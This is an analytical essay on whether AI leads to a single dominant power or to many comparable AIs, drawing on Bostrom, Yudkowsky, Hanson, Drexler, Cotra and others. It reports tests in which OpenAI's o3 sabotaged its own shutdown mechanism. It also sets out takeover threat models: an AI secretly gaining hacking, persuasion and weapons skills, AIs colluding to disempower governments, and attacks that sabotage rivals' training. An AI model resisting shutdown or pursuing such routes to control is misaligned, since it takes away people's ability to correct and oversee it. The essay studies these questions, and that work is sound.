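# One dominant AI or many: how compute concentration and scaling laws bear on the singleton debate

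## What a singleton is and what counts as a plural future

A singleton is a world order in which one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the word usually means a future in which one AI system, or the group controlling it, gains a supremacy that nobody can undo. The alternative is a plural future, which much of the literature calls "multipolar", in which multiple AIs, or the groups controlling them, hold comparable power for a long time. Which future is more likely affects how fast companies and governments should build AI, how much safety work they should do first, and whom they should worry about.

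The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave it its political meaning and named two powers a singleton would have. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere with it. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

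This definition doesn't mention AI. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, says a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Some of his examples have no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, those values and the people who hold them would together count as one agency. A moral code could also create a singleton. Suppose the code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can check who complies, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, the result is a singleton. The entry on the term in the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarises the test as whether humanity behaves roughly like a coherent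 agent.

A singleton can still contain a lot of disagreement. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where a great variety of people pursue their own ends, and adds that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, specifies that any variety a singleton allows has to stay within strict limits. The existence of many companies, AIs or governments therefore doesn't show whether there is a singleton. That depends on whether a higher authority could stop any of them, and whether anyone could stop that authority.

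Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have already grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Because the term is so broad, this forecast does not imply that one AI will take over. It gives no date, and a peaceful world federation in the year 3000 would fulfil it. The AI debate is about the narrower question of whether AI will bring about a singleton soon enough that people alive now can influence the result.

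### Models, training, compute and alignment

Today's leading AIs are models, which are very large networks of simple processing units, loosely inspired by brain cells, with connections of varying strength between them. The strengths are numbers called weights, which are learned in training rather than written by hand. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first and most compute-intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A later stage, which needs less computing power but more human labour, fits the model for use, often by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable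 ones.

Compute is the processing capacity used to train a model or to run it after training, which engineers call "inference". People measure it in arithmetic operations or in chips. For most of the past decade, developers improved models mainly by using more compute for training, in line with the fitted formulas known as scaling laws. More recently, as Bengio and colleagues describe, they have also gained a lot by letting models work longer on each question, which shifts some of the compute to inference.

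Training matters for counting AIs because it is a huge one-off expense that produces a file of numbers, and the file's owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. If the owner publishes the file, anyone with suitable hardware can run copies too. A running copy that is given a goal and some tools, such as a memory and a web browser, becomes an AI agent, which plans and acts with much less human help.

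Alignment is the degree to which an AI pursues what its developers or humanity intend. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe the alignment problem as the problem of reliably giving AIs the goals humans intend, and consider it unsolved. They trace an agent's goals to six sources: training data, rewards for good behaviour, rewards for solving problems with checkable answers, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, and the environment in which the agent works. No human fully controls that mixture. An AI has a goal, in the sense used here, if it acts as though it were rationally pursuing one, whether or not it is conscious.

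### Developers, AIs and holders of power

People who predict "one AI" or "many AIs" may be counting frontier developers (the organisations that build the best models), AIs with independent goals, or holders of final power (parties nobody else can overrule). These three counts can be very different.

Developers are the easiest to count. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) lists seven prominent models of early 2026, each from a different company: OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek. The seven models were not equally good, and the number of frontier developers depends on how close to the best model a developer's own model has to be. The count is also rather indirect evidence about who will hold power later.

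AIs with independent goals are much harder to count. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets the AI model Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, and the copies call in AIs from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Arbel and colleagues would decide whether the seventeen copies were one agent or seventeen by counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, rather than bodies or files.

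A story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows why. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's misdeeds won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty carries on, and anyone who deals with them should treat them as one agent.

By that test, a million copies of one model can amount to a single agent. If one company runs them all with the same weights and instructions, and every copy works toward the same end regardless of which copy achieves it, there is no rivalry among them for an outsider to exploit. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, takes its name from an aspen grove in Utah that looks like a forest but is one organism. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* makes a related argument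 about software copies of human brains, that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

Copies can also develop different goals, because identical weights fix only some of the six sources of an agent's goals. Each copy may have a different user, different instructions and months of its own memories. A goal can also be tied to the agent that has it, as when someone wants to climb Kilimanjaro and is not satisfied when a friend climbs it.

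There is little evidence on how actual models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy, the ones already inclined to resist did so more often, which Arbel and colleagues take as a sign that some models extend their self-concern to copies. That may be right, but the effect was comparatively small, and the added sentence may just have made the shutdown sound more dramatic. Researchers cannot yet settle the question by inspecting the weights either, because they cannot read a model's goals from them. Since two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, any forecast of the number of "AIs" is uncertain.

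Holders of final power are what Bostrom's definition counts. Take five AI companies that compete fiercely, each with its own models, under a government that can inspect their chips, veto their products and shut them down. If that government has no rival anywhere within reach, the world is a singleton with five frontier developers in it. If a second government with its own AI companies sits across the ocean, it is not. Some invented cases show how the numbers vary:

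| Case | Frontier developers | AIs with independent goals | Holders of final power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs a million like-minded copies of one model, and nobody can resist it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five companies with separate models answer to one world government | 5 | 5 or more | 1 |
| One company publishes its model, and thirty states adapt it to their own ends | 1 | 30 or more | 30 |
| Five companies' AIs escape control, stay rivals, and hold each other in check | 5 | 5 | 5 |

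Authors do not always say what they are counting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, count superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human. They call an outcome unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. They assume that these AIs will act on their own to gain and keep power, in which case counting AIs gives much the same result as counting holders of power. Without that assumption, the two counts can differ. A dozen superintelligences obeying one world government would look multipolar by a count of AIs but would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

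Singer and Garzino Demo use "many" in another sense, to mean a diverse team of AI agents. They argue that scientific breakthroughs will come from such teams and not from a lone superintelligent agent, because a diverse team searches more widely and is slower to settle on a wrong answer. They may well be right, but one company could own every agent on the team, so a future that is "many" in this sense could still be a singleton.

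### From one AI to a very large population

The plural future closest to a singleton is an oligopoly, in which a handful of distinct AIs, or their owners, compete and bargain in a rough balance. Each is large enough that its choices change everyone else's. Game theory is the natural tool for studying this case because the outcome depends on who would ally with whom and which deals would hold. The opposite extreme is a population of millions or billions of AIs, where economics and evolutionary theory are more useful because no single AI matters much. These AIs might live in an orderly market with laws and property rights, or they might copy themselves until they reached the limits of the available energy, with selection favouring the kinds that copied fastest.

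The number of AIs does not determine where a world falls on this scale, because power may be very unequal. If one AI out of ten controlled most of the world's compute, the ten would hardly be peers, but there would be no singleton as long as the other nine could jointly block the leader. The United States held a roughly similar position among states in the 1990s. It was far stronger than any rival but could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. A world can also move along the scale. If two surviving AIs make an agreement that neither can break, and act on it as one, they have in effect become a single agency.

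### Why the number matters for strategy

If there is going to be one winner, almost everything depends on who gets there first and whether their AI is aligned when they do. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, which the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, would end the contest. A more careful project that finished second might never get to use its safer AI. The winner would have no second try either, because a misaligned singleton could by definition prevent anyone from correcting it. These two pressures pull against each other, since every month spent on alignment is a month in which a less careful rival may finish. A developer who believes in a single winner is therefore tempted to do only as much safety work as the race allows, with a very foggy idea of how much that is. (The same belief is a good reason for everyone to agree to slow down.)

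If many actors hold power, one that arrives six months late loses some market share and perhaps some influence, but not the whole future. If the first very advanced AI turns out badly, people can still learn from it before they build the next one. Developers worked out today's alignment techniques in much the same way, by trial and error on earlier models. A single misaligned AI is also less dangerous when other AIs exist, provided that enough of them are aligned and that attack is not much easier than defence. Alignment still matters in such a world, and competition might weaken it over the years, but the future does not depend on any single attempt to align an AI.

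Whether people expect one dominant AI or many affects what they do long before anyone knows the answer. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that picturing a single AI is a deeply ingrained habit in the field. Benchmarks rank individual models, forecasters ask for the date of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people at all intellectual work), and most alignment research studies humanity's relation to one possibly misaligned agent. Some of their evidence is weak. They take the title of an OpenAI document, "Planning for AGI and beyond", as a sign of belief in one machine, though "AGI" there may refer to a kind of technology, as "electricity" does. The habit still seems real, and researchers who prepare for only one agent could be badly unprepared for thousands.

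### The claim under test

The claim is that a singleton remains possible, while plural futures are more likely and deserve preparation. Its parts need different kinds of evidence.

A singleton is possible if there is at least one workable route from the present to lasting supremacy, and the existence of many competing companies does not refute that. Judging whether a singleton is likely requires comparing it with the alternatives over a stated period. Someone could share Bostrom's view of the eventual outcome and still expect many AIs of comparable power for the next hundred years. The relevant evidence for the nearer period is how much extra compute improves AI, who owns that compute, how far rivals lag, whether AI-run research widens the gap, whether a lead turns into control, and how governments respond.

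Whether plural futures deserve preparation depends on how likely they are, how much is at stake in them, and how far work done now would change them. A future with a 20 per cent chance may therefore merit more work than one with an 80 per cent chance. Saying that plural futures deserve preparation also does not imply that they would be desirable. Someone who thinks a plural future is likely might prepare hard for it because they expect it to go badly.

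## The case for a single dominant AI

The argument that AI will bring about a singleton, and fairly soon, has five premises:

1. AI can improve AI, because designing AI is intellectual work and a capable enough AI can do it.
2. The improvement compounds, because a better AI is also a better designer of AI.
3. The first project to start this process pulls away from the rest.
4. A large enough lead allows the leader to stop its rivals.
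5. An agent with goals has reason to stop them, since they could interfere with whatever it wants.

Premises 1 to 4 are mainly about technology, and premise 5 is about motives. The conclusion needs all five. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of a singleton by this route is about one in three. The argument was developed over roughly fifty years, and few of its supporters have defended every premise.

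### Good and Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the first two premises in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the passage, including this condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. The date was wrong, but his guess that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" fits today's AI systems well.

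Nothing in this reasoning requires a single winner. It would work equally well if ten laboratories built ultraintelligent machines in the same month.

In a 2008 exchange of blog posts that later became a book, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance and how much of the advance would happen within one project. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) recounts that Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies. Yudkowsky expected one AI to "go FOOM", meaning that its abilities would shoot up within weeks or even hours.

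Yudkowsky's post *Hard takeoff* (2008) argues that people have improved their technology for thousands of years with much the same brains, whereas an AI that improves itself also gets better at making improvements. Yudkowsky thought this process would either stall quickly or accelerate beyond human control, and that growth slow enough for people to follow would require an unusually exact balance of diminishing returns. A commenter named Phil objected that if nobody could calculate the trajectory, nobody could rule out a slow one. Yudkowsky replied that the speeds humans can keep up with are a tiny fraction of the possible speeds. That reply is weak because the speed of AI progress isn't picked at random from that range. As Phil pointed out, humans do all the early work, and the AI depends on them for its hardware for some time afterwards.

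Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked what returns an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on how many further fissions each fission sets off. If the number is below one, the reaction dies out (an intelligence "fizzle"). If it is slightly above one, the reaction grows at a manageable rate ("combustion"), much as the world economy has, and if it is well above one, the reaction explodes.

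The speed of growth depends on how soon each gain leads to the next, as well as on the size of the return. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out late; without that delay, the same ratio would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. In Yudkowsky's explosive case, an AI can reinvest its gains right away, by rewriting its software or getting hold of more existing computers, without waiting for a new chip factory.

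Even very fast growth doesn't produce one winner if everybody shares in it. Yudkowsky argues that the country with the most knowledge doesn't pull further and further ahead, even though knowledge helps people find more knowledge, because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8 per cent a year when Australia was growing at 3, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, left chimpanzees ever further behind because their genetic improvements could not enter the chimpanzee gene pool. Premise 3 therefore requires AI progress to behave more like genes than like ordinary knowledge. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds that self-improvement must be the fastest route to progress. A project that could advance faster by trading with the rest of the world and copying from it would continue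 to depend on it.

### Bostrom on takeoff and decisive advantage

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares its length with the usual time gap between competing projects. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects can go through it at the same time, and there may never be one far enough ahead to have a decisive strategic advantage.

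To estimate the usual gap, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The slower side lagged by about 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on launching a satellite, 1 on launching a person, 4 on the intercontinental missile, and 60 on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. These gaps are all longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Six cases from a single rivalry are limited evidence, but the conclusion for the two extremes would hold even if the estimates were quite far off.

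The outcome of a medium-length takeoff is harder to predict. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year, with nine slow months followed by three very fast ones. The change comes at what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement. If the leader starts six months before the follower, they will spend half a year in takeoff together, but the leader will reach superintelligence while the follower is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists on a steep hill, with the gap between them growing once the one in front starts down the other side.

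Followers usually catch up by copying the leader. Bostrom argues that copying gets harder when the gap is very wide, because the follower may no longer understand the leader's methods or own the equipment they require. An AI that ran its own development would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe or hire. He describes how a leading AI could use its advantage by first getting very good at improving itself, then acquiring skills such as hacking, persuasion and weapons research, and preparing in secret until nobody could resist it.

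Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on this chapter, includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technological edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the edge is enormous. He argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

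Grace's readers discussed Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Some objected that the Spaniards had many local allies and brought diseases to which they were immune. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. He has a point, because a leader may need a much smaller advantage if it can turn its opponents against each other.

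### Why the leader would stop its rivals

A power that could stop everyone else might not want to. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and could in theory have kept its monopoly by threatening to strike any country that tried to build a bomb. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the American government instead proposed to hand its monopoly to an international agency. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies would have been outnumbered in every vote.

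Bostrom gives several reasons why human groups hold back in such a position. Most people wouldn't bet everything they own on a coin toss to double it. Many follow moral rules whatever they stand to gain. Conspirators also have to worry about each other, because if sixty people in a group of a hundred can seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. And conquest by nuclear war would have been horrifying.

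None of this necessarily applies to a superintelligent AI. It might value each additional resource as much as the last, and if it were a single unified agent, it would face no threat from internal factions. With a large enough technological lead, it might disarm all other countries without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons. Bostrom concludes that a superintelligent power with a large enough advantage would be more likely than a human one to form a singleton. His argument shows that an AI could lack human inhibitions, but it doesn't show that it would.

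The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, goes further and argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, because companies will build goal-directed AI for its economic value. This is plausible and fits the rise of AI agents. But the kind of goal also matters. An AI with an open-ended goal that more resources always help has a clear reason to remove anyone who might take those resources away, while an AI asked to book a flight has much less reason to seek control of the world.

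The AI also has to act as one agent. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI could together outproduce humanity without having any strategic advantage, if different organisations controlled them for different ends. Control of new technologies is normally divided like this. The outcome depends partly on whether the developer sells its AI or hoards it, and Grace doubts that hoarding is always the stronger move. She suggests that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to seize power.

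### What slow, costly training changes

The older arguments assumed cheap hardware and rapid change. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a midsize computer cluster could do high-grade thinking much faster than a human, since hardware had advanced so much further than AI theory. Bostrom was more cautious, allowing that the first human-level AI might need expensive supercomputers that were hard to scale up, though he didn't rule out a lone hacker building it.

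A commenter called luzr told Yudkowsky at the time that an AI's code would probably be small and already well optimised, while the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned connection strengths. This describes today's models well. An AI cannot make itself much smarter by optimising a few thousand lines of code, and the usual way to get a substantially better model is to train a new one. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

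This does not weaken premise 1. Chan and colleagues report that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. But training time makes gains compound more slowly, which reduces the leader's chance of pulling away. Each gain has to wait before it can contribute to the next one, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. If every improvement needed a new three-month run, a rival three months behind would be only one generation behind.

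The expense of training has a more mixed effect. It rules out the lone hacker and makes a surprise less likely, because huge data centres are hard to hide. But it also leaves fewer, much bigger contenders. Christiano's 10,000-fold figure was for a team with a billion dollars, and it falls to a hundredfold for a company with a hundred billion.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, suggest two ways around slow training. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and they can use more efficient methods to shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability. They say it is unclear how far either approach can go. But they still think better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, and they warn that a state could use one to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

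Others reply that one project could come to dominate without a sudden takeoff. Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that this could happen even if AI progress resembled a much faster Industrial Revolution, with growth spread across many projects. A few months later he realised that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", and in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he explained the mistake and offered an improved version. The idea is still worth taking seriously, but it is not an established result.

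Another defence makes the number of AIs less important. In the comments on MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025), critics complained that the argument relied on a very fast takeoff. One said that having roughly human-level AIs for about three years would make an AI takeover look three times less likely. A defender compared AI to a dragon that people raise in a city. Experience with a weak baby dragon may not carry over to an adult that can burn the city down, even if it takes ten years to grow, and raising a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't solve the problem. This may be a good argument for fearing misaligned AI, but it doesn't support premise 3, because many uncontrollable AIs are not a singleton unless they act as one.

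### The same gap in months

In the current version of the argument, one AI could become dominant without a lone genius or a large head start. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, grants that the top companies are very close, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google staying within a few months of each other on the relevant trends for the last couple of years. But she argues that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in capability.

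A follower that stays three months behind the leader always lacks the leader's last three months of progress. If AI-run research made progress twenty times faster, those three months would contain five years of progress at the ordinary pace, roughly the gap between the models of late 2021, before ChatGPT, and those of late 2026. The follower would still reach the leader's present level three months later, but the leader could do more in the meantime.

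Cotra thinks there is "a good chance" that a company with a few months' lead around the time AI matches humans at AI research would quickly build AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. She stresses that this depends heavily on the speed of takeoff. It also requires that rivals not catch up faster by copying. If the leader pulled away, other people's AIs might be no use against the leader's. Using Claude as the example, Cotra writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." The company could sell its AI to the police and the military while training it to obey the chief executive, or keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons.

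Cotra's scenario works even if the AI is perfectly aligned with the company, so it replaces the AI's motives in premise 5 with those of a few people. This makes the premise easier to believe in one respect, because some people clearly want power. Human inhibitions would also apply again, though the fear of other conspirators would be weaker because a chief executive with a large, obedient AI workforce needs fewer human accomplices.

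*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, describes how such a race might end. In one ending, the leading American company keeps developing its AI despite signs that it is misaligned. As Cotra notes, the American and Chinese AIs then cooperate to disempower both governments. They jointly build a successor that kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the American company slows down and builds a safer AI that answers to a small committee. China's AI, which is weaker and misaligned, betrays its government in return for a share of the resources in space.

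In both endings, two AIs strike a bargain. The leader is far ahead, but the follower still has enough power that the leader benefits from offering it concessions. So premise 3 is only partly true, even in a scenario by people who take fast takeoff very seriously. A singleton emerges because the second-strongest AI chooses a deal over a war.

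## The case for many AIs of comparable power

People who expect a plural future usually accept that AI will help to build better AI, and some of them expect very fast progress. But they doubt that the first project to build such AI will get far ahead of the rest (premise 3 above), or that a lead would let it stop everyone else (premise 4). Their reasons come from economic history, the practical difficulty of becoming a singleton, theories about how intelligence grows, and the market for AI. Some of these reasons concern the number of AIs and others the number of owners, so they don't all support the same conclusion. Many of these authors also think a plural future would be safer, but that isn't evidence that it will happen. The post *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, for instance, calls for more work on such futures but doesn't try to show that they are likelier.

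### Many small, shared innovations

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson objected mainly to the idea that growth would be local, or confined to one project, and less to the idea that it would be fast. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's post, quotes a later recap in which Hanson says that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably go through a decade-long transition in the next few centuries. He says it may then double every few months, compared with every fifteen years now.

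Hanson distinguished an AI's content, its many small and modular parts, from its architecture, the few basic features that are hardest to swap out. New technologies usually start in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a standard, after which firms compete on small variations. If AI followed this pattern and improved mainly by accumulating content, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. One project could get far ahead only if architecture mattered a great deal and its team found a rapid series of deep insights about it.

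Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much an AI would have to improve to become dominant, and neither had much evidence for his estimate. Hanson thought an AI that went from unimportant to ruling the world would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, and then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude to reach advanced nanotechnology, which would make further growth possible. A million is six orders of magnitude, so on Yudkowsky's estimate Hanson's twenty insights would be enough to get from the critical point to nanotechnology.

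History gives Hanson better support. In a live debate in 2011 he discussed the arrival of humans, farming and industry, each of which made growth a hundred or more times faster. Humans displaced their competitors almost completely, because the two sides could do little to trade with or copy each other. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and half from locals copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained something from being an early centre of the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, though it needed a large economy around it. The first movers' advantage seems to shrink as sharing gets easier. But three cases are very few, and one of them went the way Yudkowsky feared. Hanson gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad somebody was working on it.

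Developments since 2008 have supported Yudkowsky on one point and Hanson on another. A contributor to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later discussion of whose predictions did better, sided with Yudkowsky on whether AIs would exchange what they had learned. Yudkowsky had argued that two AIs that each learn about apples will store the idea in incompatible forms, and developers do mostly retrain their systems without reusing old ones. The same contributor sided with Hanson on the importance of human content, because today's most useful models rely heavily on imitating people. I expect the second point to matter more for the number of AIs, because much of that human content is available to every large developer.

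Hanson also seems to have been right that progress comes in small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compares intelligence to the industrial world, which improves through lots of little things. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year. They credit this largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

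But small innovations may not be shared. A rival can copy one famous idea from a published paper, but a thousand undocumented tricks are much harder to steal. About 1,400 improvements of 1 per cent each also multiply to a factor of a million, so a company whose AIs found them quickly and published none could pull away without a major breakthrough. Hanson's argument therefore depends mostly on sharing. He expected information leaks and common standards to provide it, and thought worried developers might also buy stakes in one another.

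Yudkowsky also replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave each other behind than that AIs as a group won't leave humans behind. That reply still holds up. People could have very little power even in a future with many comparable AIs.

### AI as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues on engineering grounds against the picture of a single self-improving machine. He describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, each performing a bounded task. A translation service might benefit from superhuman knowledge of chemistry, law and history, but it does not need to contain the tools for building new AIs.

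Building AI involves many tasks, such as suggesting designs, testing them and monitoring the finished product. Developers can automate these one at a time. Each improvement speeds up the remaining work, so AI technology as a whole improves faster and faster, although no individual AI is rewriting itself. These automated services include developing new ones, so the collection can eventually cover nearly any task people want done. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services.

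On this view, a new AI arrives in a world already full of capable AIs, because the methods that produced it can produce many others, trained on different data for different purposes. Drexler finds it hard to imagine a plausible case in which more AI capability exists "in a box" than outside it. This contradicts the older story in which an AI in a basement quietly overtakes everyone.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though he had not anticipated anything like large language models. This is a bit generous. Companies do sell AI as a service and use it throughout their research, but they have also built single models that translate, write code and act as agents, so one product can be more general than the picture of separate services suggests. A collection of services can also have one owner.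 Drexler accepts that automation will probably increase the advantages of proprietary tools and large corporate resources, and claims only that it is compatible with continued decentralised development.

### What a would-be singleton needs

Another argument for plurality is that an AI (or its owner) that has just taken the lead would need several things at once to make that lead permanent, and there are reasons to doubt each of them.

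To dominate, an AI needs a lead that is long compared with the time it takes to improve. If the leader's capability doubles every *T* months and a follower moves along the same path *L* months behind, the leader is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the follower. If each doubling takes three months because it requires training a new model, a six-month lead makes the leader four times as capable. If each doubling takes a week, the same lead makes it about 67 million times as capable. Early writers expected something like the weekly case or faster, partly because computer chips perform billions of steps a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand fragments of text a second, and their long training runs put them much closer to the three-month case.

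The leader also needs returns that don't diminish. If leader and follower both keep doubling at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. But if each round of improvement brings less than the one before, as the scaling laws give some reason to expect, the ratio shrinks and the follower catches up. Even a very clever AI would also need months or years to obtain more chips and electricity.

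The leading AI then has to turn its intelligence into control before the next project catches up. Intelligence helps people gain power, but the correlation is far from perfect. An AI might do better because its knowledge is more even across subjects than any person's. But most ways of stopping a rival are slow. Elections come every few years, and a company would probably need more than a few months to earn enough to hire away its competitors' staff and buy their chips. A biological attack on the people running other projects might take weeks or months to prepare in secret, while the defenders could work openly with an AI that is nearly as good.

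Hacking is the obvious fast way to set back a rival. An intruder could delete the rival's models, or spoil their training by planting small errors that go unnoticed. Computer security has generally favoured careful defenders, and they will have AI engineers too. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that let users gain extra privileges, and drafted repairs for them. The same ability can serve an attacker who finds the flaws first, so much of this argument depends on how well a few companies protect their computers.

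One AI could also come to dominate more slowly, with a small head start compounding for years without any decisive moment. But weaker AIs could join forces against the leader.

This evidence suggests that a singleton would be difficult to achieve, but it is circumstantial and doesn't justify much confidence. The reasoning depends on AIs improving much as AI companies improve them now, by training a successor. An AI that learned continuously, as people do, or improved mainly through better software around the model wouldn't have to wait for a training run. Nobody knows how good a superintelligent AI would be at hacking either, though it is reasonable to guess that it would be very good.

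The close race among today's developers is also weaker evidence than it seems that many AIs will have comparable power. We should expect many companies to compete even if the winner takes everything. Belief in a single winner was more common when OpenAI was well ahead, and some of the recent enthusiasm for a future with many AIs may just reflect the current state of the market.

A balance of power on Earth might not last either. If a settled region of space is easy to defend, an AI that stopped its rivals from launching probes could gain almost everything without defeating them at home. It might have to maintain the ban for thousands of years or more, so this is a reason for caution about the very long run but has little bearing on the next few decades.

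### Societies of minds and their owners

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea of one giant mind as "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let people build on what others had worked out, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions handle problems that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without knowing how they affected the wider economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions, eventually trillions, of AI agents.

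They also see societies inside individual models. In a study with other researchers, they examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning often resembled a discussion among people with different views who questioned and corrected one another. The researchers prompted and amplified this conversational style, and concluded that it explained the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to hold such discussions. A model becomes more conversational even when developers reward it only for correct answers.

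This result about reasoning doesn't imply that many parties will hold power, and neither do Singer and Garzino Demo's diverse teams. Whoever runs the model controls all sides of the discussion. The historical examples have the same limitation, since an empire with a large bureaucracy is a society of minds but can still have one emperor. Evans and colleagues expect some arrangements in which one human directs many AI agents. They also describe agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results, all of which could happen in a single company's data centres. They recommend, rather than predict, that governments' AIs and companies' AIs check one another.

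Genewein and colleagues show how a society of AIs could become a single actor. They draw on philosophical work about group agents, which are organisations with beliefs and aims distinct from those of their members. A fully automated corporation could be one. Its members might be specialists that coordinate through prices and contracts or, in the extreme case, copies of a single AI.

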